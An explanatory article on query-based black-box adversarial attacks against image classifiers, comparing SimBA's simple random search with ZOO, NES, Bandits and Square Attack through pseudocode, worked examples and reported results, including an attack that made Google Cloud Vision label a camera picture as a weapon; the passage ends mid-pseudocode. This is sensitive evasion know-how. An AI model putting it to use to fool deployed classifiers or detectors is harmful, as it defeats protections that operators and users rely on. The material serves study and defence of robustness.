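# Simple query-based attacks on machine-learning models, and how they compare with more sophisticated black-box methods

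## What a black-box attack is and what makes one simple

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. For each picture, the network computes a confidence score for every class on the list and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong while a person still sees what was there before. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies this as evasion, in which the attacker does not interfere with the model's training and changes only the inputs it receives afterwards. Researchers had already described such inputs for spam filters in 2004,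 before the current interest in neural networks.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels images. The researchers started with a picture of camera equipment, which the service labelled "Camera Accessory" (87%), "Product" (82%), "Hardware" (67%) and, further down the list, "Gun" (61%). They aimed only to remove the top three labels. Without access to Google's model, they sent in altered copies of the picture, read the scores that came back, and kept the alterations that helped. The total change was too small to notice, but the service labelled the altered picture "Weapon" (94%), "Gun" (94%) and "Firearm" (76%).

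### The attacker's task

A classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Write $x$ for the original picture, $y$ for its true class and $f_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, a list of changes to add to $x$, that solves

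$$\min_{\delta}\; f_y(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\rho \;\text{ and }\; \text{queries}\le B.$$

The attacker tries to make the score of the true class as low as possible without changing the picture by more than $\rho$ or exceeding a query budget of $B$. A query is one input sent to the model together with the output it returns. Guo and colleagues state the problem in essentially this form.

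Lowering the true class's score may not change the prediction, because a class can fall to 0.3 and still have the highest score. Many attacks therefore minimise the margin loss, $f_y(x+\delta)-\max_{k\ne y}f_k(x+\delta)$, which is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox", giving a margin of 0.50. If a perturbation moves the scores to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the margin falls to 0.05 but the prediction is still "cat". An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, succeeds once the margin drops below zero. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance and pushes its score up, which is harder.

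Two norms are standard for measuring the size of a perturbation against the limit $\rho$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole list of changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The two norms permit quite different perturbations. An L-infinity limit of 0.05 lets the attacker shift every number in the picture by about 13 of the usual 256 brightness levels, but not add a single bright dot. Shifting every number that much in the 224-by-224 picture gives an L2 norm of about 19. An L2 limit of 5 would forbid this, but would allow the attacker to switch 25 of the numbers from fully off to fully on. Success rates under one norm are therefore a poor guide to success rates under the other.

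Both norms are rough proxies for how noticeable a change is to a person. Attackers outside the laboratory don't have to keep their changes small by either measure. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe phishing pages whose creators cropped, masked and blurred images to get past a commercial detector.

### What the attacker can see

The task is fairly easy in the white-box setting, where the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. The attacker can compute the gradient with one backward pass through the network. The gradient gives how fast the score changes as each of the 150,528 numbers changes. The attacker then steps in the direction that lowers the score fastest and repeats the process.

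A black-box attacker sees the model's outputs but not its weights, gradients or training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe this attacker as having "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all" of the system, and use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its weights. Even an attacker with no prior knowledge of the system sees the output of every query and uses it to guide the search. Guo and colleagues list continuous confidence scores as the one "mild assumption" behind their method, though whether it is mild depends on the service.

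An attacker may see the scores of all classes, the scores of the top few, or only the predicted label. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) matched these levels to products of the time and measured how each loss of information affected their attack. They attacked a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Every attack was targeted, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05.

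| Output the attacker sees | Example of a service (2018) | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of all classes | Clarifai's detector for indecent images, which had two classes and returned a probability | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Scores of the top few classes (in the test, only the top one) | Google Cloud Vision | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label only | Google Photos | 90% | 2.7 million |

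The jump in the last row occurs because a score changes a little with almost every change to the picture, so each query gives the attacker some information, while a label stays the same until the picture crosses the boundary between two classes, so most small changes reveal nothing. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by sending many noisy copies of each candidate picture and averaging how highly the target label ranked in the answers. That average behaves like a score, but each one takes a whole batch of queries, whereas a score-based attacker gets a score from a single query.

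These counts are out of date. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The ordering of the three levels is also less certain than it looks. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks and found only one built for the top-few-scores setting, although that is what most commercial services return. When they adapted a strong score-based attack to that setting, a label-only attack mostly beat it. Extra information cannot make the task harder, because an attacker who has the top score can always ignore it. The result shows instead that researchers had put far more work into label-only methods.

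Some attackers can't see even the model's predicted label. For example, someone who writes malware may never learn whether the detector on a victim's computer flagged it. Without any output, the attacker can't use methods that rely on repeated queries, and can only build the adversarial example on another model and hope that it also fools the detector.

### Three measures that pull against each other

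Guo and colleagues judge an attack by its success rate, the number of queries it uses, and the size of the final perturbation. The success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a misclassified version within its limits. It is easy to improve one of these measures by making another worse, so a comparison that reports only one means very little.

SimBA, the attack that Guo and colleagues introduced, can use fewer queries if it makes a larger perturbation. Each accepted step has the same length $\epsilon$ and is orthogonal to all the others, so after $T$ steps the perturbation's L2 norm is at most $\sqrt{T}\,\epsilon$. Guo and colleagues also found that the true class's probability falls, on average, almost in proportion to the step length. Doubling the step length therefore roughly halves the number of steps needed but raises the bound on the norm by a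 factor of $\sqrt2$. For example, a hundred steps of 0.2 give a norm of at most 2.0, while fifty steps of 0.4 give at most 2.8.

The trade-off between queries and success rate is easier to miss, because authors usually average the query count over successful attacks only. Imagine two attacks on the same 100 pictures. The first succeeds on the 50 easy pictures with 200 queries each and fails on the rest. The second also succeeds on the easy pictures with 200 queries each, and on the 50 hard ones with 5,000 each. The second attack is plainly better, but it averages 2,600 queries per success, while the first averages 200.

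Something like this happens in the targeted ImageNet tests of SimBA, which compare a version that changes individual pixel values with one that changes only broad, smooth patterns across the picture. The smooth version had a lower median number of queries (4,854 against 7,038) but a higher mean (8,824 against 7,899), so which version is more efficient depends on the statistic. The smooth version also failed on about 2.5% of the pictures after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them.

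Many label-only attacks start with an image perturbed so heavily that the model already misclassifies it, then shrink the perturbation while keeping the wrong label. Their success rate is 100% by construction, so the informative measure is the size of the perturbation after a given number of queries.

Queries matter because they cost money and attract attention. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 images in 2019. At that price, attacking one picture would cost about $17 with the 11,550 queries in the table's first row and about $4,000 with the 2.7 million in its last row. None of the three measures includes the attacker's own computing. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) object that when attacks use a second model to save queries, the computing needed to train that model isn't counted. Suya and colleagues want evaluations to include running time on the attacker's machine.

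### "Simple" and "sophisticated"

The crudest attack is blind noise, in which the attacker draws a random perturbation within the norm limit, sends it, and, if the label has not changed, discards it and draws another. The attacker uses the output only to decide when to stop. Random search also draws its changes at random, but it keeps a change when the score improves and builds the next one on top. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish the two methods. If a picture has a margin of 0.5, blind noise needs a single draw that removes all of it. Random search can succeed with a hundred draws that each remove 0.005, and such draws are far more common. Here, a "simple attack" is one that uses the output to decide which changes to keep, without estimating the gradient or using a second model. Blind noise does not use the output this way, so its failure is not evidence against simple attacks.

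An attack can be more sophisticated in three ways. First, it can estimate gradients better. The attacker uses a batch of queries to work out roughly which direction lowers the score fastest, then steps that way, much as a white-box attacker would. Second, it can choose its random changes better. The attacker still proposes changes, checks them and keeps the ones that help, but draws them from a distribution designed to suit the target. Third, it can use outside knowledge, usually a surrogate model, which is a network that the attacker owns and uses as a stand-in for the target. The attacker can compute real gradients on the surrogate and use them to choose better queries. This is still called a black-box attack, though the attacker may know a good deal. Suya and colleagues argue that comparisons are unfair when only one side has a surrogate, and they overturned one published claim of superiority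 by giving the older attack a surrogate as well.

An attack can be sophisticated in one of these senses and simple in the others, and this matters most for designed random search. SimBA takes fewer than 20 lines of code. Square Attack is hardly more complicated as a procedure, since its core is random search as Rastrigin described it in 1963. A programmer could copy it in an afternoon, but designing its proposals took knowledge of how image networks fail. Each proposal recolours a square patch, because of the way these networks process neighbouring pixels. The patches shrink on a fixed schedule, and under the L-infinity norm nearly every colour value in the image is at the limit of its allowed change from the first query on.

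The common claim that simple attacks are less effective depends on whether Square Attack counts as simple. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that attacks applying off-the-shelf search heuristics directly could not compete with gradient estimation on query counts, while several newer gradient-free attacks did significantly better than gradient estimation. Suya and colleagues rank efficient random search, including Square Attack, as the state of the art for norm-limited attacks that see all the scores. If designed random search counts as simple, the claim fails against gradient estimation in that setting. The claim can still hold there if such search is considered sophisticated, but it is then more a criticism of poorly designed proposals than of random search. The advantage of outside knowledge does not depend on how Square Attack is classified. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues,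 2023), a benchmark of 59 attacks, found that score-based attacks with a surrogate were more efficient in both queries and perturbation size than those without one.

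## How a simple attack works with nothing but queries

### Random pixels and local search

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) describes two attacks, one close to random noise and one that uses a search. The first, RandAdv, needs only the predicted label. The attacker picks a pixel at random, overwrites its colour values with a strong value, submits the picture and checks whether the label changed. Every trial starts again from the original picture, so one query doesn't help with the next. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes, almost 80% of randomly chosen pixels changed the label at the strongest setting. On the larger ImageNet pictures, the attack altered 50 random pixels at a time, about 0.1% of the picture, and was allowed 5,000 trials. RandAdv's weakness is that its stronger settings can push a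 pixel outside the range of values a real picture can hold.

The second attack, LocSearchAdv, uses the true class's probability to stay within that range. The attacker starts with a random 10% of the pixel positions and alters each one separately, with one query for each. The attacker then slightly changes the few pixels that lowered the probability most, and takes the squares of pixels around them as candidates for the next round. On ImageNet, the attack changed about 0.5% of the pixels on average.

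Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared the chosen pixels with a saliency map, which ranks pixels by gradient size and requires full access to the network. The top 10% of that ranking contained more than 23% of the pixels the attack had chosen, compared with about 10% for a random choice. The search had recovered part of the gradient from scores alone. But on a 224-by-224 picture, testing 10% of the positions takes about 5,000 queries before the attacker makes any lasting change.

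### The SimBA loop

SimBA, the attack that Guo and colleagues published three years later, does away with the ranking. The attacker tries one change and keeps it if the true class's probability falls, without asking whether some other change would have been better. The whole procedure, with `score` standing for the true class's probability, is:

```
delta = 0
p = score(x)                              # one query
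while the model still predicts the true class:
    q = a random unused direction from Q
    for a in (+eps, -eps):
        p_new = score(x + delta + a*q)    # one query
        if p_new < p:
            delta = delta + a*q
            p = p_new
            break
```

The first two lines set the perturbation to zero and use one query to get the starting probability. The test in the third line needs no extra query when the model returns all its scores, because the same output gives the true class's probability and shows which class has the highest score.

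On the fourth line, the attacker draws a direction from $Q$, an orthonormal basis. This is a set of directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that can be combined to make any perturbation. The simplest basis has one direction for each number in the picture, so each direction changes only one colour of one pixel. The attacker never draws the same direction twice, so two steps cannot cancel each other out, which would waste queries, or add up along the same line, which would make the perturbation longer than necessary.

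The inner loop tries adding the direction and, if that fails, subtracting it. The reason for trying both is that over a short distance the score behaves almost like a straight line:

$$f_y(x+\epsilon q)\approx f_y(x)+\epsilon\,(g\cdot q),$$

where $g$ is the gradient. The attacker does not know $g\cdot q$, but if it is positive then subtracting lowers the score, and if it is negative then adding does. A failed addition is therefore good news about subtraction. It isn't a guarantee, because the score is not exactly a straight line, so the attacker spends a second query on checking.

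If neither sign lowers the probability, the attacker discards the direction for good. The attacker also never undoes an accepted change, even though one that helped early on may start to hurt the attack once others are added. A targeted attack uses the same loop, except that the attacker keeps changes that raise the chosen class's probability and stops when that class has the highest probability.

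### A worked example

In this example, a classifier takes four numbers as input. It computes $z=w\cdot x$ with $w=(2,\,-1,\,0.5,\,-1.5)$ and uses the sigmoid function to turn $z$ into the true class's probability, $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. It predicts the true class when $p$ is above 0.5, or equivalently when $z$ is above zero. The attacker sees only $p$. The starting input gives $z=1.0$, the step size is 0.3, and the attack randomly draws coordinates 3, 1 and 4, in that order.

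| Query | Change tried | $z$ | $p$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1.00 | 0.73 | |
| 1 | add 0.3 to coordinate 3 | 1.15 | 0.76 | rejected |
| 2 | subtract 0.3 from coordinate 3 | 0.85 | 0.70 | kept |
| 3 | add 0.3 to coordinate 1 | 1.45 | 0.81 | rejected |
| 4 | subtract 0.3 from coordinate 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | kept |
| 5 | add 0.3 to coordinate 4 | −0.20 | 0.45 | kept, label flips |

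The three coordinates took 2, 2 and 1 queries. The perturbation is $(-0.3,\,0,\,-0.3,\,0.3)$, and its L2 norm is $\sqrt{3\times0.3^2}\approx0.52$.

An attacker with the gradient would have changed all four coordinates at once, each in proportion to its weight. The change $(-0.32,\,0.16,\,-0.08,\,0.24)$ also brings $z$ to −0.20, and its norm is $1.2/\|w\|\approx0.44$. SimBA's perturbation is about 19% longer because it changed each coordinate it used by the same 0.3, which lowered $z$ by 0.6 on coordinate 1 but by only 0.15 on coordinate 3.

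The order of the draw also matters. If coordinates 1 and 4 come first, the label flips after three queries with a norm of 0.42. If coordinate 1 comes last, the attacker needs all four coordinates, six queries and a norm of 0.60. The penalty for not knowing the gradient is much larger in a real picture, which has far more coordinates.

A smaller step can make the attack fail. With a step of 0.1, changing all four coordinates lowers $z$ by $0.1\times(2+1+0.5+1.5)=0.5$. The attacker then has no unused directions, and the classifier still gives the right answer.

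### How long the perturbation can get

After $T$ draws the perturbation is the sum of the steps taken, $\delta_T=\sum_t\alpha_t q_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is $+\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$, or zero if the attacker discarded the direction. Its squared L2 norm is

$$\|\delta_T\|_2^2=\sum_{s}\sum_{t}\alpha_s\alpha_t\,(q_s\cdot q_t)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t^2\le T\epsilon^2.$$

The middle step uses the orthonormal basis. Two different directions stand at right angles, so $q_s\cdot q_t=0$ and every cross term disappears, while each direction has length 1, so $q_t\cdot q_t=1$. Taking the square root gives the bound mentioned earlier,

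$$\|\delta_T\|_2\le\epsilon\sqrt{T},$$

with equality when the attacker keeps a step at every draw. The three steps of the worked example did reach it, at $0.3\sqrt3\approx0.52$. If the directions could overlap, the only guarantee would be $T\epsilon$. For a hundred steps of 0.2 that is 20, against 2 with an orthonormal basis.

The bound helps the attacker choose $\epsilon$. Under an L2 limit of $\rho$, the attacker can afford $(\rho/\epsilon)^2$ accepted steps before the bound reaches the limit. With a limit of 5, a step of 0.2 allows 625 and a step of 0.1 allows 2,500. Since the probability falls, on average, almost in proportion to the step length, the total fall that the attacker can buy within the limit grows with

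$$T\epsilon=\frac{\rho^2}{\epsilon}.$$

Halving the step thus lets the attacker lower the score about twice as far at the same norm, but takes four times as many steps. This holds only while the score changes almost linearly and unused directions remain, a condition that failed in the example with a step of 0.1.

Guo and colleagues used a fixed step of 0.2 in all their ImageNet tests and found that the attack was not very sensitive to the step size. Their untargeted pixel attacks produced perturbations with an average L2 norm of 3.98, and a perturbation of that length requires about 400 accepted steps. They suggest that adapting the step during the attack would use both budgets better, but they did not try it.

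The bound covers only the L2 norm. A pixel step of 0.2 would exceed an L-infinity limit of 0.05 on the first change, so an attacker under such a limit would have to shrink the step to fit.

### Pixels or waves

The loop works with any orthonormal basis, but most take too much memory to be practical. To construct an arbitrary basis, the attacker would have to store every earlier direction to make the next one perpendicular to all of them. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, each direction takes about 0.6 megabytes at standard precision, so 10,000 directions would fill about 6 gigabytes. Guo and colleagues tested two bases that avoid this problem because the attacker can generate any direction from its index alone.

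The first is the pixel basis from the worked example, with one direction per colour value. Its perturbations are sparse and sharp. About 400 accepted steps change only about 400 of the 150,528 values.

The second comes from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a standard way of writing a picture as a sum of wave patterns. For one colour of a picture that is $d$ pixels wide and high, the pattern with frequencies $u$ and $v$ has the value

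$$q_{u,v}(i,j)=c_u c_v\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2i+1)u}{2d}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(2j+1)v}{2d}\right)$$

at pixel $(i,j)$, where the constants $c_u$ and $c_v$ give the pattern length 1. Small values of $u$ and $v$ produce broad, smooth bands of light and dark, and large values produce fine ripples. Guo and colleagues started with only the lowest eighth of the frequencies. Whenever they used those up without success, they added another thirty-second.

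A DCT step has the same length as a pixel step but spreads the change across many pixels. For a 224-by-224 picture, a step of 0.2 changes each value by at most $0.2\times2/224\approx0.0018$, less than half of one brightness level. Even at the end of the attack, the average norm of 3.06 that Guo and colleagues measured amounts to about two brightness levels per colour value if it is spread evenly. Ordinary image files store only whole brightness levels, so rounding would erase the first step and leave the score unchanged. An attacker who can submit only such files therefore needs a larger step.

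Guo and colleagues tested random directions on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. Either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true class's probability for 98% of directions in the low-frequency DCT basis, compared with 73% in the pixel basis. The average fall was also steeper in the DCT basis. This is probably partly because a large change to a single colour value moves the image outside the range where the score is roughly linear, so both adding and subtracting can fail.

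These shares determine how many queries each step takes. Suppose a share $s$ of directions has exactly one helpful sign, equally often plus and minus. A draw then takes one query with probability $s/2$ and two otherwise, which averages $2-s/2$. The average is 1.51 queries per draw for the DCT basis and 1.64 for the pixel basis. The gap is wider per accepted step, at 1.54 queries against 2.24, because that count includes queries spent on failed draws.

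Guo and colleagues report 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, depending on the data set and the model. This is slightly below the calculated minimum of 1.5 per draw, which assumes that every direction helps. Either both signs sometimes lower the probability, in which case the first try always works, or adding happens to work more often than subtracting. In both cases, the attacker tests each direction with fewer than two queries on average.

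Restricting the search to low frequencies both shrinks the space and removes the fine ripples. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) separates these effects in experiments against the top-placed defences from a 2017 competition, and reports that shrinking the space helped only when the low frequencies stayed in it. The experiments used white-box and transfer attacks, not query-based search, so they support SimBA's choice only indirectly. Still, they suggest that the DCT version works better because image classifiers are especially sensitive to smooth patterns. An attacker who picks this basis is using prior knowledge about image classifiers, even though the loop stays the same.

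That knowledge doesn't always help. On CIFAR-10, where a picture has only 3,072 numbers, the DCT version did slightly worse than the pixel version in targeted attacks, with a median of 312 queries against 297. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the smaller pictures. On ImageNet, the DCT version needed a median of 582 queries in untargeted attacks, against 944 for the pixel version.

The drawback of the DCT version on ImageNet is that roughly 2.5% of targeted attacks were still failing after 60,000 queries. (The results table in the same paper gives a success rate of 96.5%, which would put the failures at 3.5%.) Some pictures may have no adversarial perturbation within reach that consists only of smooth patterns. Adding frequencies during these attacks did not make them succeed within the query limit. Guo and colleagues think that choosing the range of frequencies separately for each picture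 could improve both the speed and the success rate, but they left this to later work.

### Why it is easy to build

The attack can be written in fewer than 20 lines of code, and the attacker chooses only the basis and the step size. A working program also needs a limit on the number of draws and a rule that keeps values within the valid range. *Black-Box SimBA Attack on 2D Spirals*, an online tutorial that attacks a classifier of points in a plane, uses a step size, a limit of 20 iterations and the bounds of the plane.

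With SimBA, the attacker needs no training data, second network or other preparation, and can see after every query whether the probability has fallen. An earlier black-box method, which Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe as the first against deep networks, took far more work. The attacker queried the target to label a set of inputs, trained a substitute network on the answers, and computed adversarial examples on the substitute in the hope that they would also fool the target. Any of these stages can fail, and the attacker can't tell from a failed attack which one did.

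SimBA also doesn't need a differentiable model, meaning one for which gradients exist, because the attacker only checks whether one number is smaller than another. The target can therefore be a neural network followed by rounding and hand-written rules, or not a neural network at all. But the score does have to respond to small changes. A single decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no thresholds, returns the same score until a change crosses a threshold, so most of the attacker's queries would leave the score unchanged and the loop would reject nearly every step.

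The objective is just as easy to change. To attack Google Cloud Vision, Guo and colleagues lowered the highest score among the original top three labels and left the rest of the loop unchanged. They expect the same approach to work on speech recognition and game-playing programs, since these also produce continuous scores, but they did not test this.

The method needed little adjustment between targets. Guo and colleagues moved it from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 without tuning, and all the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded within 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, they attacked DenseNet-121 and Inception v3 as well as ResNet-50. DenseNet-121 was the easiest of the three, and the pixel version succeeded on almost every picture within 6,000 queries. Inception v3 was much harder, and some pictures took more than 10,000. An attacker therefore can't rely on the query count from one model when planning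 an attack on another.

The attacker decides whether to keep each change by comparing the new score with the last accepted one, so they have to wait for each answer before choosing the next query. Sending a thousand queries at once would therefore not finish a single picture a thousand times faster, but the attacker can work on many pictures in parallel.

### Where SimBA came from

According to one account, SimBA began as a baseline, a simple method that researchers wrote to compare with a more elaborate attack. The elaborate attack used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that the attacker fits to the scores seen so far. The model predicts the scores of untried pictures and how uncertain each prediction is, and the attacker uses these predictions to choose the next query. The researchers were supposedly surprised when SimBA's random loop did better.

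The account seems to go back to Kilian Weinberger, one of SimBA's five authors. He gave an invited talk at a workshop where researchers looked back on their own published work and how it came about. The workshop was part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, whose schedule dates the talk to 11 December 2020 (NeurIPS, 2020). The conference's page for the talk, *Invited: Kilian Weinberger*, has no abstract, so these records confirm that he spoke but not what he said about SimBA.

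The 2019 paper does not mention Gaussian processes, and none of the six rival attacks in its comparison uses one. Some of its wording fits the story, though. Guo and colleagues call SimBA a "perhaps surprisingly strong baseline" and say they deliberately left out refinements to keep it simple. The account is plausible, but even if it is accurate, the paper does not include the comparison it describes, so the account can't count as evidence that random search beats attacks based on Gaussian processes.

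## How more sophisticated black-box methods work

SimBA's attacker uses each query only to learn whether the score fell. They ignore how far it fell and don't use the directions that worked well to choose the next one. More sophisticated methods measure the size of the change, use earlier results, generate better candidate changes or use another model. Each improvement requires more code, settings, computation or assumptions about the target.

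### Measuring the gradient one number at a time

The most direct way to use the size of a change is to measure the gradient with it, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did in *ZOO*. The attacker raises one number in the picture by a tiny amount $h$ and queries the model, then lowers the number by the same amount and queries again. The slope is the difference between the two answers divided by the distance between the two inputs:

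$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $f$ is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, and $e_i$ is the direction that changes only number $i$. SimBA can also use two queries on one coordinate, but the attacker learns only a sign from them. An attacker who knows the slopes can change the sensitive numbers a lot and the others hardly at all. In the earlier example with four inputs, eight queries would recover the proportions of the weights (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5), and therefore the shortest perturbation.

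Measuring the full gradient for a real picture takes far too many queries. Inception v3 takes 268,203 numbers as input, so one full gradient requires 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues' attack therefore picks 128 of the numbers at random in each iteration, measures their slopes with 256 queries and updates only those numbers.

On ImageNet, the attack also shrinks the search from 268,203 unknowns to 3,072 by looking for a perturbation of only 32 by 32 pixels and stretching it over the whole picture. Some pictures have no adversarial perturbation at that resolution. For these, the attack starts at 32 by 32, then moves to 64 by 64 and 128 by 128. On the finer grids, it samples more often from the regions it has already changed most, which usually lie around the main object.

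Chen and colleagues tried all this on a deliberately hard case. Inception v3 classified a picture as a bagel with 97% confidence, and they tried to change the label to "grand piano", which started at 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the preference for important regions it needed 17,403 iterations, and without the gradual refinement it was still failing after 20,000. These results come from only one picture, but they suggest that restricting the search mattered more than any refinement of the slopes. SimBA's low-frequency basis also restricts the search, but without measuring slopes.

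ZOO also has a more complicated objective. In an untargeted attack, the attacker minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Bigl\{\log f_y(x+\delta)-\max_{k\ne y}\log f_k(x+\delta),\;0\Bigr\}.$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second is the margin loss computed on logarithms. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. If a rival class's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the ordinary margin hardly changes, but the logarithm of that probability rises by 0.69.

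All this gives the attacker more to build and tune than SimBA's basis and step size. They have to choose the constant $c$, which Chen and colleagues searched for up to nine times per picture on small images but fixed at 10 on ImageNet, where searching took too much computation. They also need an update rule, and ZOO uses Adam, which keeps running averages of the past slopes for every coordinate. Once the attack had succeeded, these old averages kept pushing the score down when the attack should have been shrinking the perturbation, so Chen and colleagues reset them at that point. An untargeted ImageNet attack ran for up to 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, and took about 20 minutes on one graphics card, while the attack on the bagel took 260 minutes.

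### Probing every number at once

An attacker can also test a change to every number in the picture with a single query. Ilyas and colleagues built their 2018 attack on this. The attacker draws a random direction $u$, with an independent Gaussian value for each number, and queries the model at $x+\sigma u$ and $x-\sigma u$. Over a short distance, the difference between the two scores, divided by $2\sigma$, is close to $g\cdot u$, which measures how far the gradient $g$ points along $u$. The attacker repeats this for $m$ directions and averages:

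$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\bigr]\,u_i .$$

Each term is roughly $(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i$, so a direction gets more weight the more closely it aligns with the gradient $g$, and negative weight if it points the other way. The components perpendicular to the gradient are positive as often as negative, so they slowly average out. The method is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), and papers call the attack either NES or QL, for "query-limited".

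Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate, with $\sigma=0.001$. The attacker then moves every number up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of the estimate, and clips the result to the L-infinity limit. Their targeted attacks took a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps at 50 queries each. The NES attacker uses the 50 probes only to choose the direction of the next step, whereas SimBA can keep any change it tests.

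Suppose the attacker of the four-input classifier draws the directions $(1,1,-1,1)$ and $(1,-1,1,1)$, limited to +1 and −1 to keep the arithmetic short. Their dot products with the weights are −1 and 2. Multiplying each direction by its dot product gives $(-1,-1,1,-1)$ and $(2,-2,2,2)$, which average to $(0.5,-1.5,1.5,0.5)$. (The attacker sees $p$, not $z$, but that only multiplies both terms by about the same factor.) The first three signs are right and the fourth is wrong. After four queries, a step of 0.3 against these signs lowers $z$ from 1.0 to 0.4. Measuring each coordinate separately would have taken eight queries but given all four signs correctly, and a step of the same size would then have lowered $z$ to −0.5 and flipped the label.

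Rough estimates of the gradient can be enough on real pictures too. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave a one-step attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the numbers in the gradient and random signs for the rest. Since random signs are right half the time, about 60% of the signs were correct overall. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the pictures.

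The attacker can save queries by measuring the unperturbed picture once and comparing every probe with it, which makes the estimate one-sided. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* that $Q$ directions then take $Q+1$ queries instead of $2Q$, or 21 instead of 40 for the 20 directions they used.

The saving comes with a risk, which Hayes (2018) measured in *A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples*. He ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-like pictures, always aiming at the class that the model considered least likely, and varied the length of the probes. These are his results for directions made of +1 and −1:

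| Probe length | Two-sided: success rate | Two-sided: median queries | One-sided: success rate | One-sided: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 14,586 | 9.88% | 50,206 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 17,442 | 91.59% | 23,816 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 19,916 | 99.89% | 10,244 |

The best one-sided attack used the fewest queries, while the worst nearly always failed. The likely reason is that the score curves as the attacker moves away from the picture, which adds roughly the same amount to the score on both sides. Subtracting one side's score from the other's cancels this amount, but a one-sided difference includes it in the estimate of the slope. Hayes also found that random directions made of Gaussian values, uniform values or plain signs worked about equally well.

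The one-sided version worked best with probes about a fortieth of one brightness level long, the same length ZOO uses. Rounding in an image file would erase such a probe, as it would SimBA's first smooth step. With longer probes, the one-sided estimate was unreliable.

### Reusing what earlier queries found

An NES attacker estimates each gradient from scratch. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance, so reducing the number of queries further required a prior. They found two. First, the gradient changes slowly as the attack proceeds. Successive gradients along the path of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, just as they tend to have similar colours.

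Their attack, Bandits, builds both priors into the search. The attacker keeps a running guess $v$ at the gradient. In each round, they test the guess with a random change added and with the same change subtracted, and move $v$ towards whichever version affected the model more. They then move the picture along the updated guess. A round takes two queries instead of 50, because the attacker only corrects the old estimate. To use the second prior, the attacker stores the guess on a coarse grid and gives every pixel in a block the same value. With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, a 224-by-224 colour picture has 9,408 unknowns instead of 150,528.

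Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured how much each prior helped on Inception v3. With an L-infinity limit and 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of the pictures. Reusing old estimates lowered the failure rate to 11.6%, and adding the blocks as well lowered it to 4.6%.

The code is still short, but it has more settings to tune: the size of the blocks, the length of the probes, how fast the guess changes and how fast the picture changes. Blocks are also useful only when adjacent input values are related. A malware detector might take a list of file properties in no particular order, and averaging adjacent entries would make no sense.

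### Designing the random changes

Square Attack goes back to random search, but its proposals differ from SimBA's in almost every respect. The L-infinity version, with `margin` standing for the margin loss and `eps` for the limit, is:

```
z = x + vertical stripes of +eps or -eps
best = margin(z)                       # one query
for i in 1 ... N:
    if best < 0: stop                  # the label has changed
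    h = side length from the schedule
    pick a random h-by-h square
    z_new = z, with each colour in the square
            reset to x + eps or to x - eps
    m = margin(z_new)                  # one query
    if m < best:
        z = z_new
        best = m
```

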